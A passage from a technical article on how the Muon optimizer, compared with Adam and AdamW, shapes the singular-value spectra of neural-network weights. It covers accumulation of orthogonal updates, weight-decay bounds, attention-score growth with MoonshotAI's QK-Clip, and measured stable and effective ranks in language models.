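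This suggests switching from Muon to AdamW late in training. Shen and colleagues tried this on a 250-million-parameter language model trained for 20,000 steps. Using AdamW for the last 1,000 to 4,000 steps gave a lower final validation loss than using Muon throughout with either of two learning-rate decay schedules. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Adam, momentum, noise and nonlinearity

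The exact solutions don't cover Adam, because its entry-by-entry rescaling can turn the singular directions away from those of the data, leaving no simple equation for the singular values. But in a linear network whose matrices are all diagonal, sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, follows exactly the same path as spectral gradient descent. In the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, Adam also relied on the digit less well than SGD did. Whether learning is sequential or simultaneous may therefore distinguish SGD from both Adam and Muon more than it distinguishes Adam from Muon.

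Momentum seems to have little effect on the growth pattern. Vasudeva and colleagues ran Muon with a momentum of 0.9 on their linear model and found that the components still grew at similar rates, including with a finite sample of data. Momentum also doesn't stop the overshooting. When Dragutinović and colleagues added it to spectral gradient descent, the singular values still oscillated around their targets.

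The exact model also omits noise, which is a more serious problem. In that model, a component that has reached its target has no gradient, so the update stops changing it and loses rank, as in the example with targets of 10 and 1. In real training, sampling noise remains in almost every direction and orthogonalization enlarges it, so the update doesn't lose rank as components reach their targets.

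Nonlinear networks don't have a fixed list of components with known targets, because the features entering each layer change as the earlier layers learn. The linear curves can still be a fair approximation. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on 32 input patterns with a tree-like structure, and its components followed nearly the same S-shaped curves as in the linear network. They cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

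## Why flat update steps need not produce flat weight matrices

Every Muon update has a nearly flat spectrum, but a trained weight matrix is the sum of its initial values and thousands of updates. If we leave out weight decay and assume exact orthogonalization, T steps of size η give

W_T = W₀ − η(O₁ + O₂ + … + O_T),

where every Oₜ is an orthogonal matrix. A sum of orthogonal matrices need not be orthogonal. For example, take two 2 × 2 diagonal matrices, one with 1 and 1 on its diagonal and the other with 1 and −1. Both are orthogonal, but their sum has 2 and 0 on its diagonal and therefore has rank one.

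Steps that move the weights equally far along two directions can still add up to very different totals over a long run. If the steps along the first direction always have the same sign, they add up to T step lengths after T steps. If the sign along the second changes at random, most of the steps cancel and the total is only about √T step lengths, as in a random walk. After 10,000 steps, the weights have moved about 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second.

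### One persistent direction among 1,000

Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix starts at zero and takes 10,000 steps of size η. Every step maps one fixed input direction to one fixed output direction. It maps the other 999 input directions to the remaining output directions by a random orthogonal matrix, drawn independently each time.

The persistent direction ends with a singular value of 10,000η. Collins and Male (2011), in *The strong asymptotic freeness of Haar and deterministic matrices*, proved that the spectral norm of a sum of p independent random orthogonal matrices approaches 2√(p − 1) as the matrices become larger. For 10,000 steps, this puts the upper edge of the other singular values at about 200η. Their root-mean-square size is 100η, so the stable rank of the weights is

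(10,000² + 999 × 100²) / 10,000² ≈ 1.1,

although every step had a stable rank of 1,000.

The imbalance takes time to build up. The stable rank after T steps is about 1 + 999/T, which is 11 after 100 steps and 2 after 1,000. A decaying learning rate hardly changes the result. Collins and Male also give a formula for steps of unequal size. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the persistent singular value is 5,000η, the edge is about 115η and the stable rank is 1.13.

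This is an idealization, because no direction in a real network stays fixed for a whole run while all the others are pure noise. The outcome depends heavily on how many directions persist:

| Persistent directions | Largest singular value | Stable rank | Effective rank, plain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200η | 250 | 800 |
| 1 | 10,000η | 1.1 | 560 |
| 100 | 10,000η | 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 10,000η | 1,000 | 1,000 |

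The spectrum is perfectly flat only if every direction persists. With no persistent direction, the sum of the updates looks like a random Gaussian matrix, whose singular values range from nearly zero up to the edge. In the middle rows, going from one persistent direction to 100 raises the stable rank from 1.1 to 100 but lowers the effective rank from 560 to 150, because the 999 small singular values that account for most of the effective rank in the first case become negligible next to 100 large ones.

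A direction can stand out even when the steps don't always have the same sign along it. If they have one sign 52.5% of the time and the opposite sign otherwise, the expected total is still 500η, which is 2.5 times the edge, and the stable rank is about 40.

The persistent directions need not be those with the largest gradients. In the river-valley picture that Shen and colleagues used, the gradient is largest across the steep walls, where it keeps changing sign, while progress along the river is slow but steady. *AMUSE* (2026) measured how much of each update lies in the high-curvature directions of a three-layer network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. The share was much smaller for Muon than for SGD or AdamW, mostly because of orthogonalization, but even this small share could make the weights oscillate between the walls. The strongest direction of the momentum may therefore contribute little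 to the final weights, while a weak but steady one can become their top singular direction.

In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) were surprised to find that the weights of Muon-trained language models had low stable rank despite the full-rank updates. The accumulation argument makes this less surprising, though it can't predict the stable rank of a particular layer.

### How one step changes a singular value

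To see what a single step does, write a singular value of the weights as σᵢ = uᵢᵀWvᵢ. A small step ΔW changes the matrix and also turns uᵢ and vᵢ slightly. Since both vectors keep length one, they can only turn at right angles to themselves, which has no first-order effect on σᵢ. If σᵢ differs from the other singular values, this leaves

change in σᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ.

The first-order change in a singular value σᵢ of W depends on the singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ of W, so the update's singular values alone don't determine it. If ΔW = ηO with O orthogonal, the change can be anywhere from −η to η, and it equals η only if O maps vᵢ to uᵢ.

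If the step is η times a random orthogonal matrix of width 1,000, a singular value typically changes by η/√1,000, or about 0.03η. The step still moves the output for vᵢ by a vector of length η, but almost all of that vector is perpendicular to uᵢ. Writing the update in the weights' singular directions, as UᵀΔWV, separates the two effects. The 1,000 diagonal entries change the singular values, and the 999,000 off-diagonal entries rotate the singular directions. For a random step, the diagonal accounts for 0.1% of the squared Frobenius norm. An update that isn't aligned with the weights therefore mostly rotates their singular directions. Goyal and Ramkumar derived the same split and found that real updates are also mostly rotation.

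The first-order formula can't explain why random steps still produce singular values of up to 200η. This growth comes from the second-order terms, which Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, worked out for the largest singular value. Let aⱼ = uⱼᵀΔWv₁ and bⱼ = u₁ᵀΔWvⱼ, the entries that mix the top direction with direction j. The additional change in σ₁ is the sum over all j > 1 of

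(aⱼ + bⱼ)² / 4(σ₁ − σⱼ) + (aⱼ − bⱼ)² / 4(σ₁ + σⱼ).

Neither term can be negative, so even steps with no first-order effect slowly increase the top singular value. The first term is largest when σⱼ is close to σ₁. For a pair of neighbouring singular values, the same mixing increases the larger one and decreases the smaller one.

*From SGD to Spectra* derives this repulsion for training noise that is equally strong in all directions. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) found that the strength of the repulsion depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. Both papers study SGD-like training, but the assumption of equally strong noise probably suits Muon's steps better than SGD's. Noise therefore tends to spread out a flat weight spectrum, even when no update direction persists across steps.

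Li also gives a condition for a step to lower the stable rank. To first order, it does so if

u₁ᵀΔWv₁ / σ₁ > ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / ‖W‖_F²,

which means that the top singular value grows by a larger percentage than the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix.

### Do full-rank updates align with the weights more often?

A different argument is that flat updates make the weights' largest singular values grow because the updates have so many directions. When Moonshot first tried to extend Muon to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the largest attention scores in some heads kept growing. In its experiments, this happened more readily with Muon than with Adam. Bai, Bao and colleagues, in *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, suggest that a full-rank update is more likely to contain a singular pair that lines up with one of the weights' pairs, so that the two singular values add. Su (2025), in *Advancing Muon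 Further on its Scale-up Journey*, describes the same idea as "collisions" between singular vectors.

The first-order formula partly supports this. A random rank-one update with spectral norm η changes a given singular value of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by about 0.001η, compared with 0.03η for a random orthogonal update. But chance alignments are as likely to shrink a singular value as to enlarge it, so their combined effect over T steps grows only as √T. It grows in proportion to T only if the alignment keeps its sign, which full rank alone doesn't ensure.

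The attention scores don't show which kind of growth occurred. Their upper bound contains the product of the spectral norms of the query and key matrices, so the bound grows in proportion to T even if both norms grow only as √T. Su describes the observed growth as linear or faster, and only faster-than-linear growth would suggest persistent alignment. He also considers close alignments rare, which would explain why only a few heads in each layer had the problem.

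### Initial weights, momentum and imperfect orthogonalization

The final spectrum also depends on three things that the idealized example leaves out. The first is the initial matrix. Suppose its entries are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, which gives it a spectral norm of about 2. With η = 0.001, the persistent direction contributes a singular value of 10 and the random steps contribute singular values of at most 0.2. The stable rank is then about 11, compared with 1.1 without the initial weights, because those weights supply most of the squared Frobenius norm. With η = 0.01, the updates are ten times larger and the stable rank is 1.2. Two runs with the same optimizer can therefore end with very different spectra because one moved further from its starting point.

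In a small GPT studied by Aarts and colleagues, the weight spectrum started as random matrix theory predicts for random entries and ended as a mixture of that spectrum and additional structure. The initial matrix matters less if weight decay gradually removes it. It doesn't matter for the output matrices in Goyal and Ramkumar's language models, because those matrices started at zero.

Momentum and correlated gradients make successive steps resemble one another. With μ = 0.95, a gradient influences the momentum for roughly 20 steps. As a crude model, suppose the random part of the update stays the same for 20 steps and is then replaced. The 10,000 steps then contain only 500 independent ones, each 20 times as large. The edge rises from 200η to about 890η and the stable rank from 1.1 to 3. Short-lived correlations therefore make the weights flatter, whereas correlations that last for the whole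 run have the opposite effect. Momentum can also help a persistent direction grow, because averaging out noise before orthogonalization makes a weak but steady signal easier to separate from the noise.

Incomplete orthogonalization has a relatively small effect. Five Newton–Schulz iterations raise a normalized singular value of 0.0001 only to about 0.05, but if its direction persists for 10,000 updates, it still accumulates to almost 500η, well above the edge. For the large singular values, the error is less than a factor of two, while persistent directions exceed the edge by a factor of 50.

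*HTMuon* (2026) compared exact orthogonalization with Newton–Schulz in training on the web-text dataset C4, and Newton–Schulz performed better. Its updates had visibly uneven singular values, which were smaller in directions that probably contained mostly noise. Such unevenness would also reduce the random part of the accumulated weights, making the persistent part more prominent.

### When flat steps do flatten the weights

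Flat steps make the weights flatter if they keep enlarging all of the weights' singular values at once. This happens in the matrix-factorization problem that Rhee and colleagues studied. Once the singular directions have aligned with the target, uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ equals η for every component still below its target. These singular values grow while their differences stay the same, so their ratios approach 1.

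The worked matrix from the first section shows how strong this effect can be. It starts with singular values of 1 and 0.03 and a stable rank of 1.9. Adding 1 to every singular value changes them to 2 and 1.03 and raises the stable rank to 266. Adding 10 instead changes them to 11 and 10.03 and raises the stable rank to 832.

Flat updates produce flat weights only if each update has the same singular directions as the weights, with the same sign in all of them. The singular values must also still be growing, because they eventually stop at different values set by the data. Shen and colleagues analyse a similar case, which they call the "spectral river", where the weights differ from the solution only in their singular values. In that case each step changes only the singular values, but real training need not reach this state.

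Weights can also keep a high stable rank without any persistent directions. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) studies LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the existing weights. It assumes that each new gradient has no preferred direction, regardless of earlier training. Under this and some further conditions, the combined update from Muon keeps a stable rank of at least a fixed fraction of the maximum. The first row of the table is a similar case, with a stable rank of a quarter of the width. But the assumption is doubtful for real training, because a gradient with no preferred direction carries no consistent information about what to learn.

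### Measurements that distinguish the cases

Neither the stable rank nor the size of the final weights can show how training produced them. At width 1,000, a stable rank of 250 could come from 250 persistent directions or from none. Li assumes that normalization layers make the loss insensitive to the scale of a weight matrix, and derives that its Frobenius norm grows as t^(1/4) under SGD and t^(1/2) under Muon. These growth rates don't determine which singular values grow.

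The cosine between the weights and the update, both treated as long vectors, is more informative. If the update steadily enlarges every singular value of a flat weight matrix, the cosine is 1. For the worked matrix, it would be 0.71 under equal growth, and in the example with one persistent direction, it is about 0.03 at the end. Li measured the cosine in 24 matrices of a small GPT after 48,000 steps with Muon, and the average was within 0.001 of zero. This rules out strong growth across the spectrum at that point. But Li measured only one late checkpoint, when many components may have already stopped growing, and a rise in a few singular values could be offset by a fall in others.

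Dolatabadi and colleagues instead compared subspaces, measuring the distance between the top 64 output directions of the weights and those of the update in the key matrices of a 600-million-parameter model. Muon's updates stayed far from the weights' top directions throughout training, and farther than the updates of their own optimizer, which limits the update's rank. This is weak evidence about alignment. The singular values of a Muon update are nearly equal, so small errors in the Newton–Schulz iteration largely determine which 64 directions rank as the top ones.

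A better test is to compute uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ for every singular direction of the weights and keep its sign. Values that stay positive and roughly equal mean the weights are becoming flatter. If the values are positive mainly for the top directions, relative to their singular values, the spectrum is becoming more uneven. Small values of mixed sign indicate rotation. Goyal and Ramkumar found that under Muon the part of the update that changes singular values was spread almost evenly over the weights' directions. But this share doesn't include the sign, so steady growth and random fluctuation could look the same.

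We can test for persistence by fixing a pair of directions u and v and summing uᵀΔWv over many steps. The absolute value of this sum, divided by the sum of the absolute values, is 1 if the terms never change sign and about 1/√T if their signs are random. If only the first and last checkpoints are available, the best test is to subtract the initial weights from the final ones and compare the singular values of the difference with the edge expected from random steps, which is about 2η√T for a constant learning rate and no weight decay. This estimate has to allow for momentum, which raised the edge more than fourfold in the crude model above. Singular values far above the corrected edge show that some directions persisted.

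## How weight decay, clipping and constraints limit singular values

Without weight decay, an update direction that persists for 10,000 Muon steps adds 10,000 step lengths to the weights. Weight decay limits this growth by gradually shrinking the contribution of old steps, so it controls how large a singular value can become and how much of the run the final spectrum reflects. Other methods change the singular values more directly, and some fix part or all of the spectrum in advance.

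### The 1/λ bound and the averaging window

With decoupled weight decay, one Muon step is

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)Wₜ − ηOₜ,

where Oₜ is the orthogonalized momentum and has a spectral norm of at most 1. The spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms, so

‖Wₜ₊₁‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖Wₜ‖₂ + η.

If ‖Wₜ‖₂ is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ. Weights that start within the bound therefore stay within it. If they start above it, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ.

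Applying the rule repeatedly gives the weights after T steps:

W_T = (1 − ηλ)ᵀW₀ − η(O_(T−1) + (1 − ηλ)O_(T−2) + (1 − ηλ)²O_(T−3) + …).

After a long run, the weights are −1/λ times a weighted average of updates from about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the bound on the singular values, 1/λ, is 10, and the average covers about 500 steps. An update's contribution falls to 37% of its original size after 500 more steps and to 1% after 2,300. The initial weights shrink at the same rate.

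Weight decay changes the earlier example with one persistent direction among 1,000. The persistent singular value approaches 10, while the random steps level off at a root-mean-square singular value of √(η/2λ) = 0.32, with an upper edge of 0.63. The stable rank settles at 2.0, compared with 1.1 after 10,000 steps without decay. The spectrum ends up slightly flatter because decay limits how long a direction can accumulate, even though each decay step shrinks all singular values by the same fraction. Lowering the learning rate lengthens the window over which updates accumulate. With enough training at η = 0.002, the edge would fall to 0.2 and the persistent direction would stand out more.

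In practice the bound also depends on how Muon scales its updates. Five Newton–Schulz steps can produce singular values of up to 1.2, which raises the bound from 10 to 12. The shape factor s also multiplies the bound. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, Bernstein's factor changes the original bound of 10 to 5, and Moonshot's changes it to 128.

### Muon as constrained optimization

Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved the same kind of bound for any optimizer with decoupled weight decay whose updates are bounded in some norm. The entries of AdamW's updates are roughly 1 at most, so the entries of its weights stay within about 1/λ. This hardly restricts the singular values, because a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with entries of 10 can have a spectral norm of 10,000. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) adds a spectral limit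 to AdamW by clipping the largest singular values of its updates, which lowered validation loss and produced smaller weights.

Chen and colleagues proved the stronger result that Muon with weight decay minimizes the loss subject to the constraint ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1/λ. If training has converged, the update O and the decay cancel, so O = −λW. In every direction where some gradient remains, O has a singular value of 1, so W has a singular value of 1/λ. Where the gradient has vanished, successive steps can partly cancel, and the singular value of W can settle anywhere below 1/λ.

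In a single linear layer with whitened inputs and target singular values of 10 and 1, Muon with weight decay λ and very small steps brings each singular value to its target or to 1/λ, whichever is smaller. Gradient descent with the same decay brings each singular value to its target divided by 1 + λ.

| Weight decay λ | Bound 1/λ | Final singular values, Muon | Final singular values, gradient descent |
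|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 and 1 | 9.1 and 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 6.7 and 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.3 and 0.33 |

Under Muon, weight decay caps the largest singular values of a weight matrix and leaves the others unchanged. Strong enough decay makes all the singular values equal, but only by preventing the layer from fitting its targets.

The convergence proof assumes a smooth loss, exact orthogonalization, a learning rate that falls toward zero and gradient noise that vanishes. With a fixed batch size, the guarantee includes an error that longer training doesn't remove. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so Muon may settle at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions but isn't a minimum.

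Chen and colleagues checked the bound in a ResNet-18 trained with λ = 2. Singular values that started above the bound of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The bound also held in larger image networks and in language models of up to 300 million parameters, with λ = 2 or 4. These values are 20 and 40 times the typical 0.1, so the experiments don't show that the bound has much effect in ordinary language-model training.

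They also compared the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with Muon and with AdamW. They describe the singular values under Muon as consistently regularized and found no such effect under AdamW. The comparison uses histograms and doesn't include a measure of rank. A limit on the largest singular value doesn't determine how even the others are.

### Why attention scores can still explode

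In attention, the score between tokens i and j depends on two weight matrices at once:

score = (W_q xᵢ) · (W_k xⱼ) / √d,

where d is the size of a head's query and key vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one token scores 10 higher than another, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight. These scores are also called attention logits.

The 1/λ bound is far too loose to control attention scores. In a model of width 1,024, a normalized input has length of about 32. If the query and key matrices both reached a spectral norm of 10 and the head dimension were 64, a score could be as high as 32 × 32 × 10 × 10 / √64 = 12,800.

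Growth in one matrix also amplifies steps in the other. To first order, a step changes the product W_qᵀW_k by ΔW_qᵀW_k + W_qᵀΔW_k. Muon's steps in each matrix stay the same size as the weights grow, so their effect on the scores can increase. With η = 0.02, the spectral norm of the change in the product is at most 0.04 when both matrices have norm 1, but it can reach 0.4 when both have norm 10.

*Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret et al., 2026) argues that an update's effect on attention depends on the difference between the largest and smallest change in the scores, which Muon does not measure. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. If the difference is r, at most tanh(r/4) of the attention can shift between tokens, which is 24% for r = 1 and 76% for r = 4. The paper therefore limits the spectral norm of the first-order change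 in the query-key product, which leads to the same optimization problem as the existing method Compositional Muon. The derivation leaves out rotary position encodings, which most current language models use.

### How MuonClip rescales the query and key matrices

When Moonshot trained a test model with plain Muon, the largest attention score quickly passed 1,000. The model had 53 billion parameters, with 9 billion active for each token. According to Bai and colleagues, scores this high usually cause loss spikes and occasionally make training diverge. In the smaller Moonlight, the largest score had risen to 120 and then fallen without intervention.

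Su describes several remedies that failed. Stronger weight decay would have hurt performance, and lower learning rates for the query and key matrices didn't work. Capping the scores just before the softmax didn't keep the underlying products from growing. Normalizing the queries and keys works in ordinary attention, but Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which doesn't build the full keys when generating text. Normalizing only parts of the queries and keys controlled the scores but badly damaged performance on long contexts.

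Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, uses the scores themselves to decide when to shrink the weights. After each Muon step, it does the following for every attention head:

1. Take the head's largest score S in the current batch.
2. If S exceeds a threshold τ, compute γ = τ/S.
3. Multiply the head's query and key matrices by √γ each, which multiplies their product by γ.

With τ = 100 and S = 400, both matrices shrink by half. In latent attention, all heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ. MuonClip combines Muon with QK-Clip, weight decay and Moonshot's update scaling.

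When QK-Clip multiplies a whole matrix by √γ, it preserves the singular directions and the ratios between singular values. But models often store the query matrices of all heads as one large matrix. Shrinking only some of its rows can change both, so an SVD of the large matrix partly reflects which heads QK-Clip has rescaled.

Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its attention scores began to exceed 100 after about 7,000 steps. QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the heads during the first 70,000 of roughly 220,000 steps and was not needed after that. Su suggests that weight decay can bring the scores down by itself once training has passed its unstable early phase. In a 3-billion-parameter model, even a QK-Clip threshold of 30 had a negligible effect on the loss.

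*Motif 3* (2026) uses an attention design in which several query heads share one key matrix. In preliminary experiments, repeated clipping shrank the shared keys toward zero faster than training could restore them, so *Motif 3* changed how the rescaling is divided between queries and keys.

Large attention scores also occur without Muon and aren't always harmful. Su observed them in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with Adam. In *MUON-RT* (2026), the largest score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about 4,800 before fine-tuning and stayed within 1% of that value under both AdamW and Muon. Biases added to the queries and keys caused these scores, so limiting the weight matrices alone might not have prevented them.

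### Fixing the largest singular value

Several methods act directly on the singular values of the weights. The table shows how some of the operations in this section change the example matrix, which has one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.03.

| Operation on the weights | Singular values afterwards | Stable rank | Effective rank, plain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0.03 | 1.9 | 922 |
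| Ordinary weight decay of 2% | 0.98 and 0.0294 | 1.9 | 922 |
| Rescaling to a spectral norm of 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.015 | 1.9 | 922 |
| Clipping singular values at 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.03 | 4.6 | 970 |
| Subtracting 0.02 from each singular value | 0.98 and 0.01 | 1.1 | 728 |
| Setting all singular values to 1 | 1 and 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, call Muon "half-aligned" with the spectral scaling condition because it controls the size of the updates but lets the weights drift. Their optimizer keeps the largest singular value of each hidden matrix at a fixed multiple of √(fan-out/fan-in). It chooses the steepest-descent step that satisfies u₁ᵀΔWv₁ = 0, so the top singular value doesn't change to first order, and then rescales the matrix to remove the small remaining error. This constraint makes weight decay unnecessary in the hidden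 layers. The other singular values can move freely below the limit, so the spectrum may or may not become flat.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps, and the spectral-sphere optimizer reached it in 19% fewer. The learning rate had been tuned for AdamW. Each spectral-sphere step took 11% longer than a Muon step, so Muon reached that loss in slightly less time. A simpler version rescales the weights but otherwise takes ordinary Muon steps. It added 1% to Muon's step time and averaged 56.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the full method, 55.3% for Muon and 54.8% for AdamW. Most of the benchmark gain over Muon therefore seems to come from fixing the weights' size.

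*Pion* (2026) goes further and keeps all of a weight matrix's singular values fixed during training. It updates the matrix by rotating it from the left and the right, which changes only its singular directions. If the matrix starts with random Gaussian entries, its spectrum still looks untrained at the end, however much the layer has learned. A method that detects learned structure by measuring how a spectrum differs from a random one would miss what the layer learned.

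### Spectral weight decay

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) introduces a form of weight decay that subtracts the same amount ηλ from each singular value instead of the same fraction. To do this without an SVD, the method applies Muon's Newton–Schulz steps to the weights themselves and subtracts ηλ times the result. Subtracting 0.02 removes 2% of a singular value of 1 but two-thirds of a singular value of 0.03, so the method pushes the weights toward low rank.

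In a 257-million-parameter LLaMA model trained with Adam, λ = 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. Low-rank matrices are also easier to compress. Allowing a 4% increase in loss, Andriianov and colleagues could compress a 500-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 after ordinary decay. They used effective rank, computed from plain singular values, to guide how many directions they kept. Keeping fewer directions than the effective rank sharply damaged the model, and stable rank didn't indicate this threshold.

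The strength needed depends on the optimizer. Reaching an average effective rank of about 300 required λ = 0.8 with Adam, 0.4 with Muon and 4 with Lion, an optimizer that applies the signs of the momentum's entries. Muon's loss rose steeply as the rank fell, whereas Adam and Lion gave a better trade-off between rank and loss. Andriianov and colleagues suggest that Muon's training dynamics may counteract the concentration of the spectrum.

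The one-layer example with targets of 10 and 1 suggests a possible mechanism. Under gradient descent, spectral decay with λ = 0.5 lowers the final singular values to 9.5 and 0.5. Under Muon, each step can raise a singular value by η while decay removes only 0.5η, so both singular values still reach their targets. If λ exceeds 1, decay removes more than a step can add, and both fall to zero. In real training, gradient noise makes the average update along a direction smaller than a full step, so this threshold is less sharp, and spectral decay could erase directions that Muon was learning slowly but steadily. Unlike ordinary weight decay, spectral decay also sets no upper limit on singular values, because its pull doesn't increase with the singular value.

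### Manifold Muon and truly flat weights

Bernstein (2025), in *Modular Manifolds*, proposed a version of Muon that keeps every singular value of the weights at 1. The matrices that satisfy this form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold. For a matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs, the condition is WᵀW = I, and a small step A preserves it to first order only if

WᵀA + AᵀW = 0.

Manifold Muon takes steps along the surface. An optimizer could instead take an ordinary step and project the weights back onto it, but the distance moved would no longer match the learning rate. Bernstein's reasons for constraining the weights are mostly practical: their norms can't explode, the relative size of each update is known, and a matrix that stretches all inputs equally behaves more predictably. Xie and colleagues consider the constraint too rigid, since a square orthogonal matrix can't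 amplify one input direction or suppress another, and other parts of the network would have to do that.

The singular values of these weights are all equal, so an interpretability method has no top singular direction to find. The singular values carry no information about what the layer has learned, because all of that information is in how the matrix maps inputs to outputs. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, an SVD can still identify the input directions that the matrix maps to zero.

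## Measured weight spectra of models trained with Muon and Adam

Ordinary Muon doesn't predetermine the singular values of the weights, so we have to measure how even they become. In most published comparisons, Muon's weights have a flatter spectrum than Adam's or AdamW's, but Muon's spectrum is still far from flat. Training settings other than the optimizer may explain part of the difference.

### Dense language models

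Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter NanoGPT on the web-text dataset FineWeb for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds. They computed four measures from the squared singular values of the weights: the effective rank, the normalized entropy, the share of the total held by the ten largest values, and the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile.

By all four measures, Muon's spectra were flatter than Adam's in the value and output matrices of attention and in the MLP matrices. The percentile ratio ignores the largest singular values, so Muon must have made the rest more even as well as reducing the share of the largest ones. The spectra of the query and key matrices were flatter too. The difference appeared from the start of training. Muon's results hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's varied more and fluctuated during training. Models with a gated MLP showed the same pattern.

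Wang and colleagues also found flatter spectra under Muon in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, but the difference was small in some matrices. In the gated version of the model, the effective rank of the gate matrix stayed between roughly 1,050 and 1,130 under both optimizers, out of a maximum of about 1,300. A random Gaussian matrix four times as long as it is wide has an effective rank of about 88% of the maximum, so by this measure neither optimizer moved the gate matrix far from a random spectrum.

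### Other architectures and tasks

Liu and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. At several checkpoints, they averaged the normalized entropy, which they call SVD entropy, within each group of matrices. It was higher under Muon in every group, and the gap was widest in the routers, the matrices that choose the experts. Wang and colleagues object that this grouping obscures which matrices matter most for Muon's advantage. Moonshot AI has released intermediate checkpoints of Moonlight and its AdamW counterpart, Moonlight-A, so other researchers can measure each matrix separately.

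Smaller studies mostly agree. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports higher stable rank and entropy under Muon than under Adam throughout training, in the query, key and value matrices. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) covers three architectures designed to respect the symmetries of their input and trained to classify 3D shapes. In all three, most layers had higher stable and effective ranks under Muon than under Adam. In one, the effective rank of the final layer's activations was also about twice as high under Muon.

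In the small experiments of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, the stable rank of the weights collapsed under AdamW in a NanoGPT trained on Shakespeare, but not in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Muon preserved stable rank in both. A low-rank result under AdamW in a language model may therefore not carry over to other tasks or kinds of network.

SOAP, like Muon, is associated with flatter weight spectra. Andriianov and colleagues trained models with several optimizers, using the same weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The weights trained with Muon and SOAP had higher effective ranks than those trained with the other optimizers, which had similar effective ranks to one another. SOAP doesn't set the singular values of its updates to 1, so this effect doesn't require exactly flat updates.

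### Stable rank in Qwen3, Moonlight and Kimi K2

Dolatabadi and colleagues described Muon-trained weights very differently, as having "pronounced low-rank structure". They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer language model, on 16.8 billion tokens, about 1.4 times the compute-optimal amount. They divided the stable rank of each matrix by the highest value possible for its shape and averaged the results over layers. In the MLP matrices, this normalized stable rank was somewhat higher under Muon than under AdamW, but far below 1. The results for the attention matrices were similar.

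Dolatabadi and colleagues also measured the released weights of Moonlight and Kimi K2 and again found that the stable rank was a small fraction of the maximum, so low stable rank isn't limited to small models or short runs. Neither measurement included an AdamW comparison, so they don't show how much difference Muon made at that scale.

A normalized stable rank of 1 is a demanding standard, because even untrained weights are well below it. A square random Gaussian matrix has a value of 0.25, and one three times as long as it is wide has 0.40. We therefore need to compare the final value with the initial one to see the effect of training.

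In Qwen3-0.6B, stable rank dropped sharply at the start under AdamW and then levelled off, while under Muon it stayed high for the first few hundred steps and then settled gradually. This fits the accumulation argument, since a persistent direction needs many steps to stand out under Muon, whereas AdamW's updates are already larger in a few directions.

*Muon^p* (2026) also reports a slow decline under Muon, here in effective rank computed from plain singular values. The weights' effective rank fell much faster, especially early in training, under a variant of Muon that raises the momentum's singular values to a fractional power instead of setting them to 1. Muon is more similar to this variant than to AdamW, so this comparison is better evidence that flatter updates slow the loss of rank in the weights.

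*Musec* (2026) reports that Muon's updates to the attention and MLP matrices of a medium-sized NanoGPT have nearly full rank.

### How the same weights can be both flatter and low-rank

Wang and colleagues compare Muon with Adam, while Dolatabadi and colleagues emphasize how far Muon falls below the maximum. Their metrics also give different weight to the head and the bulk of the spectrum. The effect can be large, as in a constructed example where a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix has singular values between 0 and 2, except that the largest is replaced with an outlier of 10 or 30.

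| Spectrum | Stable rank, share of maximum | Effective rank, squared values | Normalized entropy | Share of squares in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no outlier | 25% | 610 | 0.93 | 4% |
| Outlier of 10 | 1.1% | 460 | 0.89 | 12% |
| Outlier of 30 | 0.2% | 58 | 0.59 | 49% |

If Muon produced the matrix in the middle row and Adam the one in the last row, Muon's weights would have a much flatter spectrum by effective rank and entropy, but a stable rank of only 11 out of 1,000. One outlying singular value can lower the stable rank this much while barely changing the entropy, which depends mostly on the other 999 values.

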